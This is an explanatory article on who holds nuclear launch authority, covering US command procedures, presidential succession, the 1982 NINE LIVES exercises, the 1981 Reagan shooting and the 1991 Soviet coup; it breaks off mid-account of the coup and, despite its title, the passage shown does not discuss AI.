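# Who decides in a nuclear crisis: succession, error and AI in nuclear command chains

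## How a nuclear order is given and who may give it

A nuclear command chain consists of the people, procedures and communications that carry a nuclear decision from the first warning of an attack to the crews who launch the weapons. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. US officials call their chain nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that NC3 has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

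Launch authority is the recognised right to order the use of nuclear weapons, as distinct from the physical ability to fire them. Lewis and Tertrais (2019) compared all nine nuclear states in *The Finger on the Button* and found that in most, if not all, the authority is held at a much higher level than the ability. A US president can order a launch but cannot fire a missile. A US submarine crew fires its missiles but has no right to decide on a launch, and it needs an unlocking code that arrives with the order.

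### A US order from warning to launch

The threat of a surprise missile attack on the United States shaped the American chain more than any other case. When a large rocket lifts off, infrared sensors on US satellites detect its heat almost at once. Ground stations process the data and send it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, a joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack; US Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, the main post for passing on a president's orders. Later in the flight, radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can track the missiles and estimate where they will land.

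Staff and commanders then judge what the detections mean. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Pentagon's nuclear handbook, divides this work into surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. Sensors report an event. Staff combine the reports with one another and with intelligence, and hold voice conferences with the sensor sites to check that the information is valid. A commander then estimates how likely it is that an attack is under way. For North America that commander is the head of NORAD; the head of Strategic Command validates missile warnings for the rest of the world. The assessment that reaches the president therefore includes the commander's own judgement as well as sensor data.

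Commanders look for dual-sensor confirmation, which means that two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, both support an attack report. Two satellites of the same design could both mistake the same glare for a rocket plume. Radar, which detects radio echoes, has faults of its own but would probably not make that mistake at the same moment. The rule affects how confident a commander can be in an assessment, but it does not bind the president. *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's study for the Federation of American Scientists, points out that a president under severe time pressure might order a launch before the ground radars have provided any information.

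If the early reports look serious, officers open an emergency conference, a secure call that grows as more senior people join. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once headed Strategic Command, described this to Knight-Boyle as a "graduated set of activities that occur from the bottom up". Advisers first try to confirm the warning. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's senior military adviser, usually join before the president does. In a massive surprise attack, the officers would probably bring in the president immediately. When the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the call becomes a nuclear decision conference, a more formal procedure run by the duty officer at the Pentagon command centre.

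The head of Strategic Command would probably brief the president on the options in the "black book", which a military aide carries near the president at all times in a briefcase known as the "football". Planners write the options in advance to fit the president's guidance, and lawyers review them. Staff cut the book down to a simple menu after Jimmy Carter complained that the war plans were too dense to use in a hurry. The president may also wait, or ask for a strike that is not in the book. Strategic Command can put together a new option with a few weapons fairly quickly, but in a crisis it would not have time to plan one with hundreds. Analysts estimate that the president might have less than ten minutes to take this in and decide.

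The order must then be authenticated, which means using codes to check that it comes from a person entitled to give it. The president has a card, the "biscuit", with a code that changes daily. An officer at the command centre gives a challenge and the president answers from the card. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish authenticating codes, which certify that an order is legitimate, from enabling codes, which unlock missiles and warheads. The president's card carries only the authenticating kind, although people often speak of "the nuclear codes" as if they armed the weapons.

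The command centre converts the order into an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted string reportedly about 150 characters long. It specifies the strike plan and launch time, and contains authentication and unlocking codes. If an attack has destroyed the fixed command centres, aircraft can send the message instead. Crews that receive the message compare its codes with those on a sealed card kept in a safe to check that the order is genuine, but they have almost no way of knowing why the president gave it.

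On a submarine, a launch takes four people, and the captain and executive officer open a safe to get the firing key. Land-based missiles are launched by vote. Five crews of two officers each are responsible for a squadron of 50 missiles, and a crew votes to launch by turning its keys together at the set time. Two votes are enough, even if the other three crews refuse. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles after launch.

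### Always and never

Many of these arrangements look odd because they have to meet two demands at once. A valid order must always lead to a launch, even after a surprise attack, because otherwise an enemy might hope to strike without suffering retaliation. The weapons must also never be launched without a valid order, whether through accident, theft or a rogue officer. Peter Feaver, a political scientist and former National Security Council official, called this the "always/never" dilemma. The demands conflict because a safeguard against unauthorised launch usually adds a way for an authorised launch to fail.

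A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until someone enters a code supplied from outside. US missile submarines were the last American force to get a control of this type, and the Pentagon finished installing it only in 1997. Until then, a crew that had lost contact with Washington could still physically launch its missiles. The lock stops a rogue crew, but it also stops a loyal crew whose message never arrived, a situation that an enemy would try to create by destroying the command centres. Britain has no such lock on its submarines. Its Ministry of Defence argued in 2007 that so many people must act together to launch that a lock would add nothing relevant.

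The vote among missile crews leans more towards "always". The squadron would still fire if enemy warheads destroyed three of its five launch centres. For the same reason, six officers who believed an order was mad or illegal could not stop the launch.

### Sole authority

In the United States, the president has sole authority to order a nuclear launch and needs no one else's consent. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

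Presidential control of nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the armed forces. Knight-Boyle shows from declassified papers that Harry Truman had little part in the order that led to Hiroshima. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff, George Marshall, approved the order, which went to the air force in July 1945 and let the date depend on the weather. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Marshall learned that a third bomb would soon be ready. He wrote by hand that it was not to be used on Japan "without express authority from the President". Three years later, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, defence officials pressed for custody of the bombs. The weapons had no locks then, so whoever held a bomb could use it. Truman refused, saying that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one.

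On 16 September 1948 the National Security Council adopted the conclusions of NSC-30, a paper on atomic warfare. These conclusions, which were a statement of policy and not an act of Congress, reserved the decision to use atomic weapons for the president, "when he considers such decision to be required". The Congressional Research Service derives the power from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, while Lewis and Tertrais describe it as a matter of tradition, if not of right. John F. Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister in 1962 that there was no logical reason for a president to have it and that "History had given him this power."

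Truman intended sole authority to make nuclear use less likely, but its defenders now mostly argue that a single person can respond to an attack in time and a committee could not.

### What advisers and officers may do

Advisers may inform the president and argue, but they have no veto. Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication", not the "chain of command". Accounts of the defense secretary's role conflict. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, testified in 2017 that the order goes from the president through the secretary to Strategic Command. William Perry, a former defense secretary, said it can go directly to the commanders and the secretary has no authority to stop it.

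Unlike advisers, officers further down the chain are obliged by US military law to obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. Under the law of armed conflict, a strike must be necessary, must distinguish military targets from civilians, and must not harm civilians out of proportion to its purpose. In a major war, the proportionality test can allow a very large number of civilian deaths. Greg Weaver, a former senior planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that an option that killed 7 million Russian civilians could count as proportionate if it would demonstrably save 170 million American ones.

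Very few people can apply the test. Missile crews in underground bunkers do not know the circumstances behind an order, and Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that they presume it is legal if it comes through the proper channel. The duty to object therefore falls on the senior officers at the command centre and on the head of Strategic Command. The Congressional Research Service expects that even their doubts about legality would lead to consultations and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

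How much discretion those officers have depends on who starts the conversation. Feaver asked the senators to separate "scenarios where the military wakes up the president" from those in which the president wakes up the military. When the military wakes the president, sensors have reported an attack and everyone on the call knows the reason for the call. Time is short, and the main dangers are a false warning and a hurried choice. An officer who delays to ask questions may deprive the country of its chance to respond.

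When the president contacts the military first, the same codes and messages apply, but no missiles are on the way, so the command centre can take its time. Kehler said that he would first have asked his own operations centre why the president was calling about nuclear weapons. In his view, the officer who receives such an order should answer "we need more information" rather than a flat no, and should bring other advisers into the call. Feaver similarly said that the president would need many people to cooperate, and that their questions would slow the process.

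Kehler and Weaver both think an unprovoked launch on an ordinary day is extremely unlikely. Their view deserves weight because they know the system from the inside, but it is a prediction about how colleagues would behave. No device in the chain blocks an authenticated order for being unwise, and Kehler conceded that the officers might in theory comply. Weaver was more worried about a president who becomes erratic during a war, when the officers would already have a reason to discuss nuclear weapons and a strike would be easier to defend as lawful.

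### US law and guidance in 2025 and 2026

US launch authority did not publicly change in 2025 or 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* describes the president's powers in the same words in its 2024 edition and in the edition current in December 2026. The Pentagon's 2024 report to Congress on nuclear strategy also reaffirmed the president's sole authority. The detailed guidance behind that report is secret, so a change to it might not become public.

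Members of Congress have tried to change the law. In January 2025 Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced a bill that would require the president to get congressional approval for a nuclear first strike. In May Representative Scott Peters proposed requiring the secretary of defense to certify to Congress that any first-strike order is valid and legal. Neither has become law. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated on 19 November, describes provisions in the two defence bills for fiscal year 2027 that call for a report and a briefing. None of the measures it lists would affect launch authority, though it is not a full survey of those bills.

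These proposals raise the always/never problem again. Knight-Boyle objects that officials would have to decide, perhaps during a crisis, whether an order counted as a first strike or as a response to an imminent attack. Requiring a second person to agree to every order would fail if that person were dead or unreachable, and it would give an unelected official a veto over an elected president. Her objections are strongest when the military alerts the president to a possible attack, and much weaker when the president initiates the order, because a delay then does little harm.

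The argument revived in 2026 during the war in Iran. Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, warned that the president's psychology raised the risk of unwise nuclear use. Under present rules, the officials they appealed to can question an order and refuse an illegal one, but cannot veto a lawful one. Meanwhile, Klippenstein (2026), in *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, published testimony in which Elbridge Colby, a Pentagon undersecretary, described work to increase the president's nuclear options.

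### Who holds launch authority elsewhere

Other nuclear states publish much less, and the comparison by Lewis and Tertrais describes their arrangements in early 2019. France came closest to the American model, because its president decides and has no formal duty to consult anyone. Russia's doctrine also gives the decision to the president, but the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff help to prepare the authorisation, and outsiders do not know whether either could block it. In Britain only the prime minister can authorise use, and one military and one civilian official authenticate the order. India assigns the decision to a council of ministers, although its 2017 military doctrine gives the final decision to the prime minister alone. Pakistan assigns it to a committee of ministers and military chiefs under the prime minister, which seeks consensus and can fall back on a majority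 vote, but Lewis and Tertrais suspect that the military would decide in practice. China's forces answer to the Central Military Commission, on which Xi Jinping was the only civilian, so the choice would probably be his, but outsiders do not know how much say other party leaders would have. A North Korean law of 2013 reserves the final order to the supreme commander, Kim Jong Un, but almost nothing is publicly known about how his order would reach the forces. Israel does not discuss its arsenal, but its prime minister probably has to involve at least one other authority, most likely the defence minister. Lewis and Tertrais found little evidence that adversaries take the more collective arrangements less seriously, which weakens the claim that deterrence requires a single person to decide.

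## Succession: who may order a launch when the leader is dead, missing or incapacitated

A state that gives launch authority to one person needs a rule for replacing that person, possibly within minutes. Under succession, the office passes to the next person in line, along with its launch authority. When John F. Kennedy died in November 1963, Lyndon Johnson became president and gained the right to order a launch along with the office's other powers.

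In devolution of command, military command passes to the next surviving commander or command post, without any change of political office. If an attack destroyed Strategic Command's operations centre, an E-6B aircraft could take over its work, but the officers on board would not gain the right to decide whether to launch.

Predelegation is a leader's advance permission for commanders to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions if they cannot reach the leader. The head of NORAD had this permission for much of the Cold War. According to Lewis and Tertrais, he had to try repeatedly to contact the civilian authorities, and could then use only low-yield defensive weapons over American and Canadian territory or waters. The permission ended in 1992.

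After a single attack, these arrangements could put three different people in charge, for example a senator in a shelter who has become president, a general in an aircraft who is the senior surviving commander, and another officer who has the dead president's permission to fire.

### The political line and the military line

The Presidential Succession Act of 1947 sets the order of succession when neither the president nor the vice president can serve. The Speaker of the House comes first, followed by the president pro tempore, who presides over the Senate in the vice president's absence. Cabinet members follow in the order Congress created their posts, beginning with the secretaries of state, the treasury and defense. The secretary of defense is sixth in line, counting from the vice president.

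Nuclear war had little to do with this order. Harry Truman asked for the act because he had no vice president, and under the previous law his successor would have been the secretary of state, whom he had appointed himself. *Presidential Succession and the Authority to Release Nuclear Weapons* (Legere and Corson, 1969), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, found only a brief discussion of nuclear attack in the Senate debate. Senator Alexander Wiley proposed adding the highest-ranking military officers to the end of the list in case an attack killed everyone on it. Kenneth Wherry, the bill's sponsor, thought this unnecessary because the senior officer would take over anyway. The act passed without Wiley's amendment.

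The 25th Amendment, ratified in 1967, covers a president who is alive but unable to serve. Under Section 3, the president tells the leaders of Congress in writing about the inability to serve, and the vice president becomes acting president, with full powers, until the president writes again to say it has ended. By 2019 this had happened three times, for a few hours each, while a president was in surgery. Under Section 4, the vice president and a majority of the Cabinet can declare the president unable to serve, and the vice president becomes acting president at once. If the president disputes this and they persist, Congress decides. Section 4 suits a stroke or a mental breakdown better than a missile attack, because someone must first consult the Cabinet, and it cannot be used when there is no vice president.

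The military line is much shorter, running from the president through the secretary of defense to the commanders. Blair (2020) pointed out in *Loose Cannons* that the law behind it allows the president to direct otherwise, which presumably explains why a launch order can bypass the secretary. If the secretary is unavailable, the deputy secretary takes over the department but is not in the presidential line. Officials long used the term National Command Authority for the president and the secretary together, which made the secretary seem the natural person to decide if the president could not.

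Johnson's own briefing shows how the two lines could diverge. On 4 March 1964 the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed him on "Furtherance", the standing orders for using nuclear weapons in an emergency. His military aide, General Chester Clifton, took handwritten notes, which Burr (2012) published in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* for the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents. According to the notes, if commanders were "unable to get President", the vice president would be in charge, and if there was "no V.P.", Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, would be.

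The vice presidency had been vacant since Johnson succeeded Kennedy, so in March 1964 the Speaker of the House, John McCormack, was next in line. Clifton's notes skip McCormack, the president pro tempore and the secretaries of state and the treasury. If Johnson had died in an attack, McCormack would have had the legal claim to the presidency, while the commanders would have looked to McNamara for orders.

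The notes are only a sketch of a briefing, and censors have removed most of the order, so the final text may have dealt with the Speaker differently. A president may also delegate powers to other officials, and Johnson may have meant to delegate this one to McNamara. But it is unclear whether such a delegation remains valid after the president who made it dies. Legere and Corson imagined an attack that killed everyone in the line of succession except the Speaker and the secretary of defense, whom the president had authorised to decide on retaliation. The Speaker would legally succeed, but in the chaos the secretary might be unable to reach him. The secretary could then either hold back, on the ground that his authority had ended when the president died, or order retaliation anyway.

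### If the whole line is lost

Legere and Corson also asked who would hold launch authority if an attack on Washington killed or cut off everyone on the list. They first considered the president's wartime emergency powers, which past presidents had used to control transport and take over property. Congress would exercise most of these powers in normal times, and releasing nuclear weapons did not seem to be one of them. The military chain of command was clear and familiar, but it exists to carry out decisions made above it.

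They concluded that the authority to order a launch belongs to the presidency because the president expresses the will of the whole electorate and stands for civilian control of the armed forces. They thought a decision on which 100 million to 200 million lives could depend should have at least that basis. On this view, the authority passes down the list in the 1947 act, and if nobody on the list is left, nobody may order a launch.

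In that case, Legere and Corson thought, the military would probably not act, because it was "geared for the receipt of release authority from a President", though they admitted that it might. Constitutional procedures could eventually produce a new president, since state governors could appoint new senators, who would elect a president pro tempore to take over. They thought a new Senate might meet within a few days, but they expected a decision on retaliation to be needed within five to fifteen minutes.

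The National Interest's *Americans Shouldn't Doubt the Nuclear Chain of Command* (2024) takes the opposite view, that if the president is incapacitated, authority "cascades down the chain of command" to the secretary of defense and the combatant commanders. The article distinguishes this chain from the political succession but cites no law or directive for the claim. A directive on nuclear command that Ronald Reagan signed in 1987 suggests otherwise. Lewis and Tertrais note that it defined "President" to include an official who succeeds to the office under the Constitution and the succession act.

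A predelegation could give commanders a lawful claim to decide, but Burr notes that the public record does not show whether any is still in force. If none is, the documents support Legere and Corson on who has the right to decide. The documents are less useful for predicting what commanders with working missiles and no president would do.

Legere and Corson proposed several remedies and saw difficulties in all of them. At least one well-briefed successor could always stay outside Washington, close to military communications. The Speaker and the president pro tempore had too much work in Congress to take turns, so the duty would fall to Cabinet members, who would all have to keep up with the president's thinking on national security. Congress could also add people to the line of succession who lived outside Washington or knew national security, such as state governors, deputy secretaries or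 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Governors would be the most likely to survive, but the Constitution requires a successor to be an "officer", and governors are not officers of the United States.

Another proposal was a prearranged conference call to all the legal successors. The most senior person to answer would decide. Even with working communications, the call would use up scarce minutes, and the people on the line might disagree about who counted as a successor. For example, if the secretary of state were dead, they might disagree about whether the under secretary could answer in his place and so outrank the secretary of defense.

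A president could also ignore the list and delegate the decision to the most capable person. Legere and Corson suggested that Truman might have preferred George Marshall, and that Dwight Eisenhower might have preferred his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. But officials who had never heard of a secret choice might not accept it when it was needed, so Legere and Corson saw a case for announcing it publicly.

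The government later adopted a limited version of the first remedy. Since 1980, one senior official, the "designated survivor", has stayed away when the rest of the leadership gathers for events such as the State of the Union address. This protects against an attack during these events, but not against one on an ordinary working day, when most of the line of succession is in Washington.

### What a successor needs

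Before a successor can order a launch, someone must locate that person. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) continuously tracks the officials in the line of succession and can contact them immediately, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2019).

Commanders must then recognise that person as president, which means knowing that everyone higher on the list is dead or unable to serve. In the 1980s, the Los Angeles Times' *Top Officials Need Training in War Crisis, Panel Says* reported that Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, expected the question of who was next in command to be "very ambiguous" if a bomb in a rental truck went off at an inauguration. Legere and Corson read the 1947 act as requiring a Cabinet member who becomes acting president to give way to a new Speaker or president pro tempore, but not to a more senior Cabinet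 colleague who turns up alive. Commanders could therefore receive an order from the secretary of agriculture and learn soon afterwards that a new Speaker had replaced him as acting president.

The successor must also be able to authenticate an order. The vice president has a separate football and code card, and the Union of Concerned Scientists (2020) says others lower in the line of succession almost certainly do too. Each set would become active only if its holder became president. An aide with another set accompanies the designated survivor.

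A successor with valid codes still needs advice and a working connection to the forces, and both can fail even when the president is alive and well. An article from the Arms Control Association describes emergency conferences during exercises and during real missile launches by North Korea and other countries. Key advisers often weren't notified in time, and sometimes none joined, leaving the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. A Cabinet secretary in a remote shelter would be harder to connect and would probably know much less about the choices.

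### The exercises of March 1982

The US government rehearsed this situation from 1 to 5 March 1982, a year after a gunman wounded Reagan. Carlucci (1982), then deputy secretary of defense, described the three linked exercises planned in a memo to Reagan. IVY LEAGUE 82 was a worldwide command exercise that ended with the execution of the main nuclear war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). NINE LIVES dealt with the continuity of the presidency, and REX 82 ALPHA with the continuity of government more broadly.

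William Rogers, a former secretary of state, played the president, and Richard Helms, a former head of the CIA, played the vice president. The official scenario is still secret, but officials described it to the *Wall Street Journal*, and the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* repeats their account. Fighting spread from South Korea to Europe. Soviet forces used chemical weapons, and the president responded with tactical nuclear weapons. On the fourth day the Soviet Union launched 5,000 megatons at the United States, including a strike on Washington meant to destroy the leadership. The attack killed Rogers's president in the White House. Helms, now president and notionally aboard the airborne command post, ordered a SIOP attack on the Soviet Union.

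Helms had the easiest kind of succession, because everyone expects the vice president to take over and the airborne command post exists to send orders. NINE LIVES tested the harder case by sending other possible successors to secret locations with small support teams. Gates (1982), in *DDI Participation in NINE LIVES IV and IVY LEAGUE 82 Exercises*, forwarded comments from CIA officers who took part.

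One of these officers served on the team of Richard Schweiker, the secretary of health and human services. Schweiker had sat on the armed services committees of both the House and the Senate, so he was better prepared than many in the line of succession, yet he struggled to understand the military's briefing on the SIOP. The officer concluded that most successors would need a lot of national security education "in very short order".

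Schweiker's advisers were also unprepared. The CIA officer had learned of the assignment four working days beforehand and received no formal briefing. Schweiker's chief of staff and the FEMA official assigned to coordinate the team had little experience of military and foreign affairs, so a representative of the National Security Council took over in practice. About 30 people were trying to manage a world war, and after the missile exchange, with both sides' bombers three hours from their targets, they became preoccupied with how to reconstitute Congress. The officer recommended a permanent group of trained staff for successors' command posts.

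Poor communications made matters worse. The exercise planners gave the intelligence team no telephone link to its support unit, so that there would be a written record. The team's members became what a colleague called "cable junkies", who answered messages instead of thinking ahead, and many of their own requests went unanswered. In IVY LEAGUE, the links to the military commanders were overloaded, and routine and priority messages never arrived. John McMahon, the CIA's executive director, complained that nobody had filtered the intelligence going to the exercise president, who received masses of facts without an assessment of what they meant.

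McMahon was also arguing for a larger CIA role, and some of the trouble came from how the planners had set up the game. Schweiker's difficulty is harder to explain away, and later evidence suggests it was not unusual. Nye and two Harvard colleagues interviewed presidents and senior officials from several administrations and reported that most of the officials knew almost nothing about what they would do in a nuclear crisis.

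The exercises were part of a larger change in planning. In 1980 Jimmy Carter had issued PD-58, a directive on continuity of government, and NINE LIVES also began under him. Older plans had tried to preserve some thirty departments and agencies. The head of the CIA's operations center wrote in 1982 that the new approach concentrated instead on the survival of presidential successors. That September Reagan signed NSDD-55, "Enduring Government Leadership", which adopted the NINE LIVES idea of dispersing and hiding the successors. The directive is still largely secret, so outsiders cannot tell how far it dealt with the problems of training and communication.

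### Rules in other nuclear states

In Russia, the prime minister becomes acting president when the president cannot serve. The constitution withholds certain powers from an acting president, but not command of nuclear forces, so Lewis and Tertrais infer that launch authority passes with the office. They found no official source that names a successor after the prime minister. However, the defence minister reportedly has a Cheget, one of the briefcases Russian leaders would use to transmit a launch order, and may therefore have emergency authority. If so, a Russian prime minister and defence minister could end up in the same position as McCormack and McNamara.

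France has a constitutional line of succession and, apparently, a separate one for nuclear decisions. Under the constitution, the president of the Senate takes over until a new election, with full power to order a strike. In the 1960s, the published line for nuclear decisions ran from the president to the prime minister and then the defence minister, omitting the president of the Senate. The current emergency procedures are secret, and each president can reportedly also name a "last resort" authority.

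Britain has no constitutional line of succession for a prime minister. Instead, the prime minister may personally choose up to three ministers as nuclear deputies, who would receive launch authority in a fixed order. Governments dropped the practice after the Cold War and restored it in 2001. It resembles the personal choice that Legere and Corson considered for American presidents, except that the deputies' names are secret. The prime minister can choose people for their judgement and distance from London, but the officials who would authenticate a deputy's launch order must know who the deputies are.

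Lewis and Tertrais found no known procedure in China for deciding who may order a launch if the leader is dead, missing or incapacitated. In early 2019, the second-ranking party leader did not sit on the Central Military Commission, and the commission's vice chairmen did not sit on the party's highest committee. Lewis and Tertrais thought the sudden loss of the leader would probably set off a succession crisis.

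## Crises in which it was unclear who held authority

The 1982 exercises simulated the president's death and required officials to find a successor. In five real episodes between 1974 and 2021, the president was alive, but surgery, house arrest, bad telephone lines, or fears about the president's judgement created doubt about who could order a launch.

### Washington, 30 March 1981

At about 2:30 p.m. on 30 March 1981, John Hinckley shot Ronald Reagan outside a Washington hotel. Reagan walked into the hospital, collapsed, and went into surgery with a bullet in his lung. Senior officials gathered in the Situation Room, the crisis centre in the White House basement, where Richard Allen, the national security adviser, put his own tape recorder on the table. Allen published selections from the tapes through the Hoover Institution in 2001. The fuller typed transcripts, beginning with the Reagan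 Library's *March 30, 1981*, leave many speakers unidentified, but they are better evidence than anyone's memoirs.

Reagan lost his means of proving his identity almost at once. He was separated from the military aide carrying the football, and hospital staff stripped off his clothes and threw them away with the authentication card still in his trousers. According to Knight-Boyle, the FBI later recovered the card from a hospital bin. An internet forum thread, *Reagan Assassination Attempt Two-fer*, quotes a Wikipedia article that says instead that the card was in Reagan's wallet, and that the FBI took it as evidence over military officers' objections and kept it for two days. The second version is less well sourced, but in both versions neither Reagan nor his aide had the card that afternoon.

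There were two more footballs. *Time* magazine, in a clipping held by the Reagan Library, reported that an aide was carrying one on the plane of the vice president, George H. W. Bush, and said the nuclear button was "right where it should be". This was legally wrong, because Bush was still only vice president. The other football was in a closet in the military aides' office at the White House. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, told his colleagues to get it, and Allen says in CBS News' *The Day Reagan Was Shot* (2001) that he kept it under his own papers all afternoon.

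Bush was over Texas when Haig, shouting down a bad line, told him to turn around. Bush's plane then had to refuel. His chief of staff, Admiral Daniel Murphy, found that the plane could exchange secure written messages but had no secure voice link. It did not land near Washington until 6:30.

At about 3:30 Edwin Meese, the president's counsellor, called from the hospital. By Allen's account, Meese reaffirmed that in Bush's absence "the national command authority" rested with Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, and said that Haig was to calm other governments. Weinberger was second to the president in the military chain of command, and he could raise the alert level of US forces. But Meese could not give him the authority to order a launch, and nobody on the tapes offers a legal basis for the arrangement.

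The officials had trouble distinguishing military command from political succession. In the Reagan Library's *Transcripts of 3/30/81 Recording (Tape 2)*, one of them tells another, evidently Weinberger, that he has the command authority but that Haig "has the succession authority". Someone asks, "Can we get that checked?" The Speaker and the president pro tempore came before Haig in the line of succession. Allen later wrote that the others in the room knew this, but on the first tape nobody objects when a voice says that the succession goes to the secretary of state. Nobody mentions the Speaker and the president pro tempore until later in the afternoon.

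Weinberger, meanwhile, told General David Jones, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to put the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, on "standby alert". Murphy asked whether that meant DEFCON 3 or 4. DEFCON is the US military's readiness scale, which runs from 5, usually the normal level, to 1, the highest. In Allen's published version, Weinberger says no and trails off. In the typed transcript he adds, "Probably Defcon 2, I guess", although he may have meant the level that a later order would bring. Allen asked whether the forces were still within DEFCON 5, and Weinberger said yes. Somebody then pointed out that the strategic forces were already at 4, their normal level.

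He also gave two accounts of what the bomber crews were doing. He first said that crews on alert were moving from their quarters to their planes, which would save about four minutes. He later said that they only had to stay in their alert quarters and could no longer move around the base. One reason for the order was that the nearest Soviet submarine was about two minutes closer than normal, and another was that nobody yet knew whether Hinckley had acted alone. *The First Year Project* (Van der Voort, 2016) collected officials' later memories of the day. Weinberger said he had been thinking of the night of Abraham Lincoln's murder, when conspirators attacked Cabinet members too. Martin Anderson, a domestic adviser, recalled that the extra submarines turned out to be there for a routine changeover at the end of the month.

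Upstairs, reporters asked deputy press secretary Larry Speakes who was running the government, and he said he could not answer. Haig rushed to the press room with Allen and announced that no alert measures were necessary or contemplated, though Weinberger had already told the Situation Room that the alert had gone up to "a standby condition". Haig then said that the Constitution placed the secretary of state directly after the vice president, and added, "As of now, I am in control here, in the White House".

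Haig's memoir, which *Time* excerpted as *Alexander Haig*, gives a different account. In it, Weinberger leaves to make a phone call and returns to say unequivocally that he has not formally raised the alert. Allen then watches Speakes on television and says, "We have to do something". Allen disputed this, saying that he had been on the phone to Meese and had not heard Speakes, and that the tapes contain no such exchange. The tapes partly support Haig about the alert. Haig had asked Weinberger whether he was raising readiness, and Weinberger had said no. Haig seems to have meant the formal DEFCON level, while Weinberger was thinking about how fast the crews could take off.

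Haig told CBS in 2001 that he had been describing who was running the executive branch, not who would succeed the president if he died. But before he went upstairs, he had told David Gergen, a White House aide, that "the helm is right here" and that it was there "constitutionally".

When Haig came back, he and Weinberger argued about whether to send up the airborne command post, a specially equipped Boeing 747. Weinberger said that until Bush arrived, the command authority "is what I have". Haig told him to read the Constitution and said they could reach Bush whenever they wanted. The plane stayed on the ground, eight minutes from take-off. Officials also cancelled an exercise in presidential succession and a NORAD exercise, planned for the next day, that would have simulated a missile attack and could have caused a false alarm.

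Nobody transferred President Reagan's powers. The historian Jeremi Suri writes in Perspectives Daily (2020) that the White House prepared a letter under Section 4 of the 25th Amendment, but Reagan came out of surgery before Bush and the Cabinet signed it. In the Reagan Library's *Transcripts of 3/30/81 Recording (Tape 3)*, officials discuss the legal options largely because a dairy bill needed a signature by the next day. One speaker insists that Reagan "is the President or he isn't" and cannot hand over only some of his powers. James Baker, the chief of staff, wanted to avoid "questions of succession and incapacity" because he expected Reagan to be able to make decisions in the morning. He was right, and Reagan signed the bill with a tube in his nose, but a response to a missile warning could not have waited until then.

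Reagan therefore kept the sole right to order a launch while he was unconscious. If NORAD had reported an attack at five o'clock, the command centre would have had an anaesthetised president without his card, a vice president with a football but no presidential powers, and a defense secretary who thought he was in command. The lawful way to transfer power to Bush was Section 4 of the 25th Amendment. Several Cabinet members were already together, but they would have needed enough colleagues for a majority, Bush's agreement and a written declaration to the leaders of Congress, all within minutes. The officers would more likely have turned to Weinberger, who was already giving instructions to Jones.

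Suri concludes that no one was in charge for many hours. Allen thought the team had worked well, and Anderson said the right response to such a crisis was to wait and find out what had happened. Waiting worked, but only because no other emergency came up that afternoon.

### The Soviet coup of August 1991

On 18 August 1991, two days before Mikhail Gorbachev was due to sign a treaty giving the Soviet republics more autonomy, a group of senior officials cut him off at Foros, his holiday residence in Crimea. They set up an Emergency Committee with the vice president, Gennady Yanaev, as its figurehead. Valentin Stepankov and Yevgeny Lisov, who prosecuted the plotters, took testimony from the officers responsible for the president's nuclear briefcase. Tsypkin (2004) translated much of this testimony in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*.

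At Foros, three officers at a time kept watch over the briefcase, a Cheget, in a guesthouse about a hundred metres from Gorbachev's house. They took orders only from him. But the KGB, the Soviet security service, controlled the gates and the telephone lines, and the off-duty officers stayed in a nearby resort, where they had no telephone, radio or television of their own.

At 4:32 p.m. the watch lost every link except a radio telephone to a nearby government exchange, where the staff would say only that there had been "a breakdown". Within minutes General Valentin Varennikov, the commander of the ground forces and one of the plotters, sent for the head of the watch, Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Kirillov. Varennikov told him that the lines were supposed to be off, that they would stay off for 24 hours and that the president knew. Kirillov tried the direct line to Gorbachev, but it was dead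 too. When he questioned a KGB general, the general replied, "It's none of your business, keep on working."

Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who ran the General Staff division in Moscow that kept the president connected to the nuclear forces, learned of the failure soon after five. According to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*, he asked someone to look into it and went home as usual. The next morning a duty officer told him that a rock slide had cut the cable. By then he had heard about the Emergency Committee on the radio, and he seems to have doubted the explanation.

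At 8:30 that morning a superior told Boldyrev to bring the president's terminal and its crew back to Moscow. Boldyrev could not pass on the order until a deputy head of the KGB let his call through. The relief crew had been turned away at the gates of Foros and had learned of the coup from a border guard's transistor radio. Both crews flew to Moscow that evening in the president's plane, with a terminal whose memory had been wiped. Gorbachev had no working terminal until he returned to Moscow early on 22 August.

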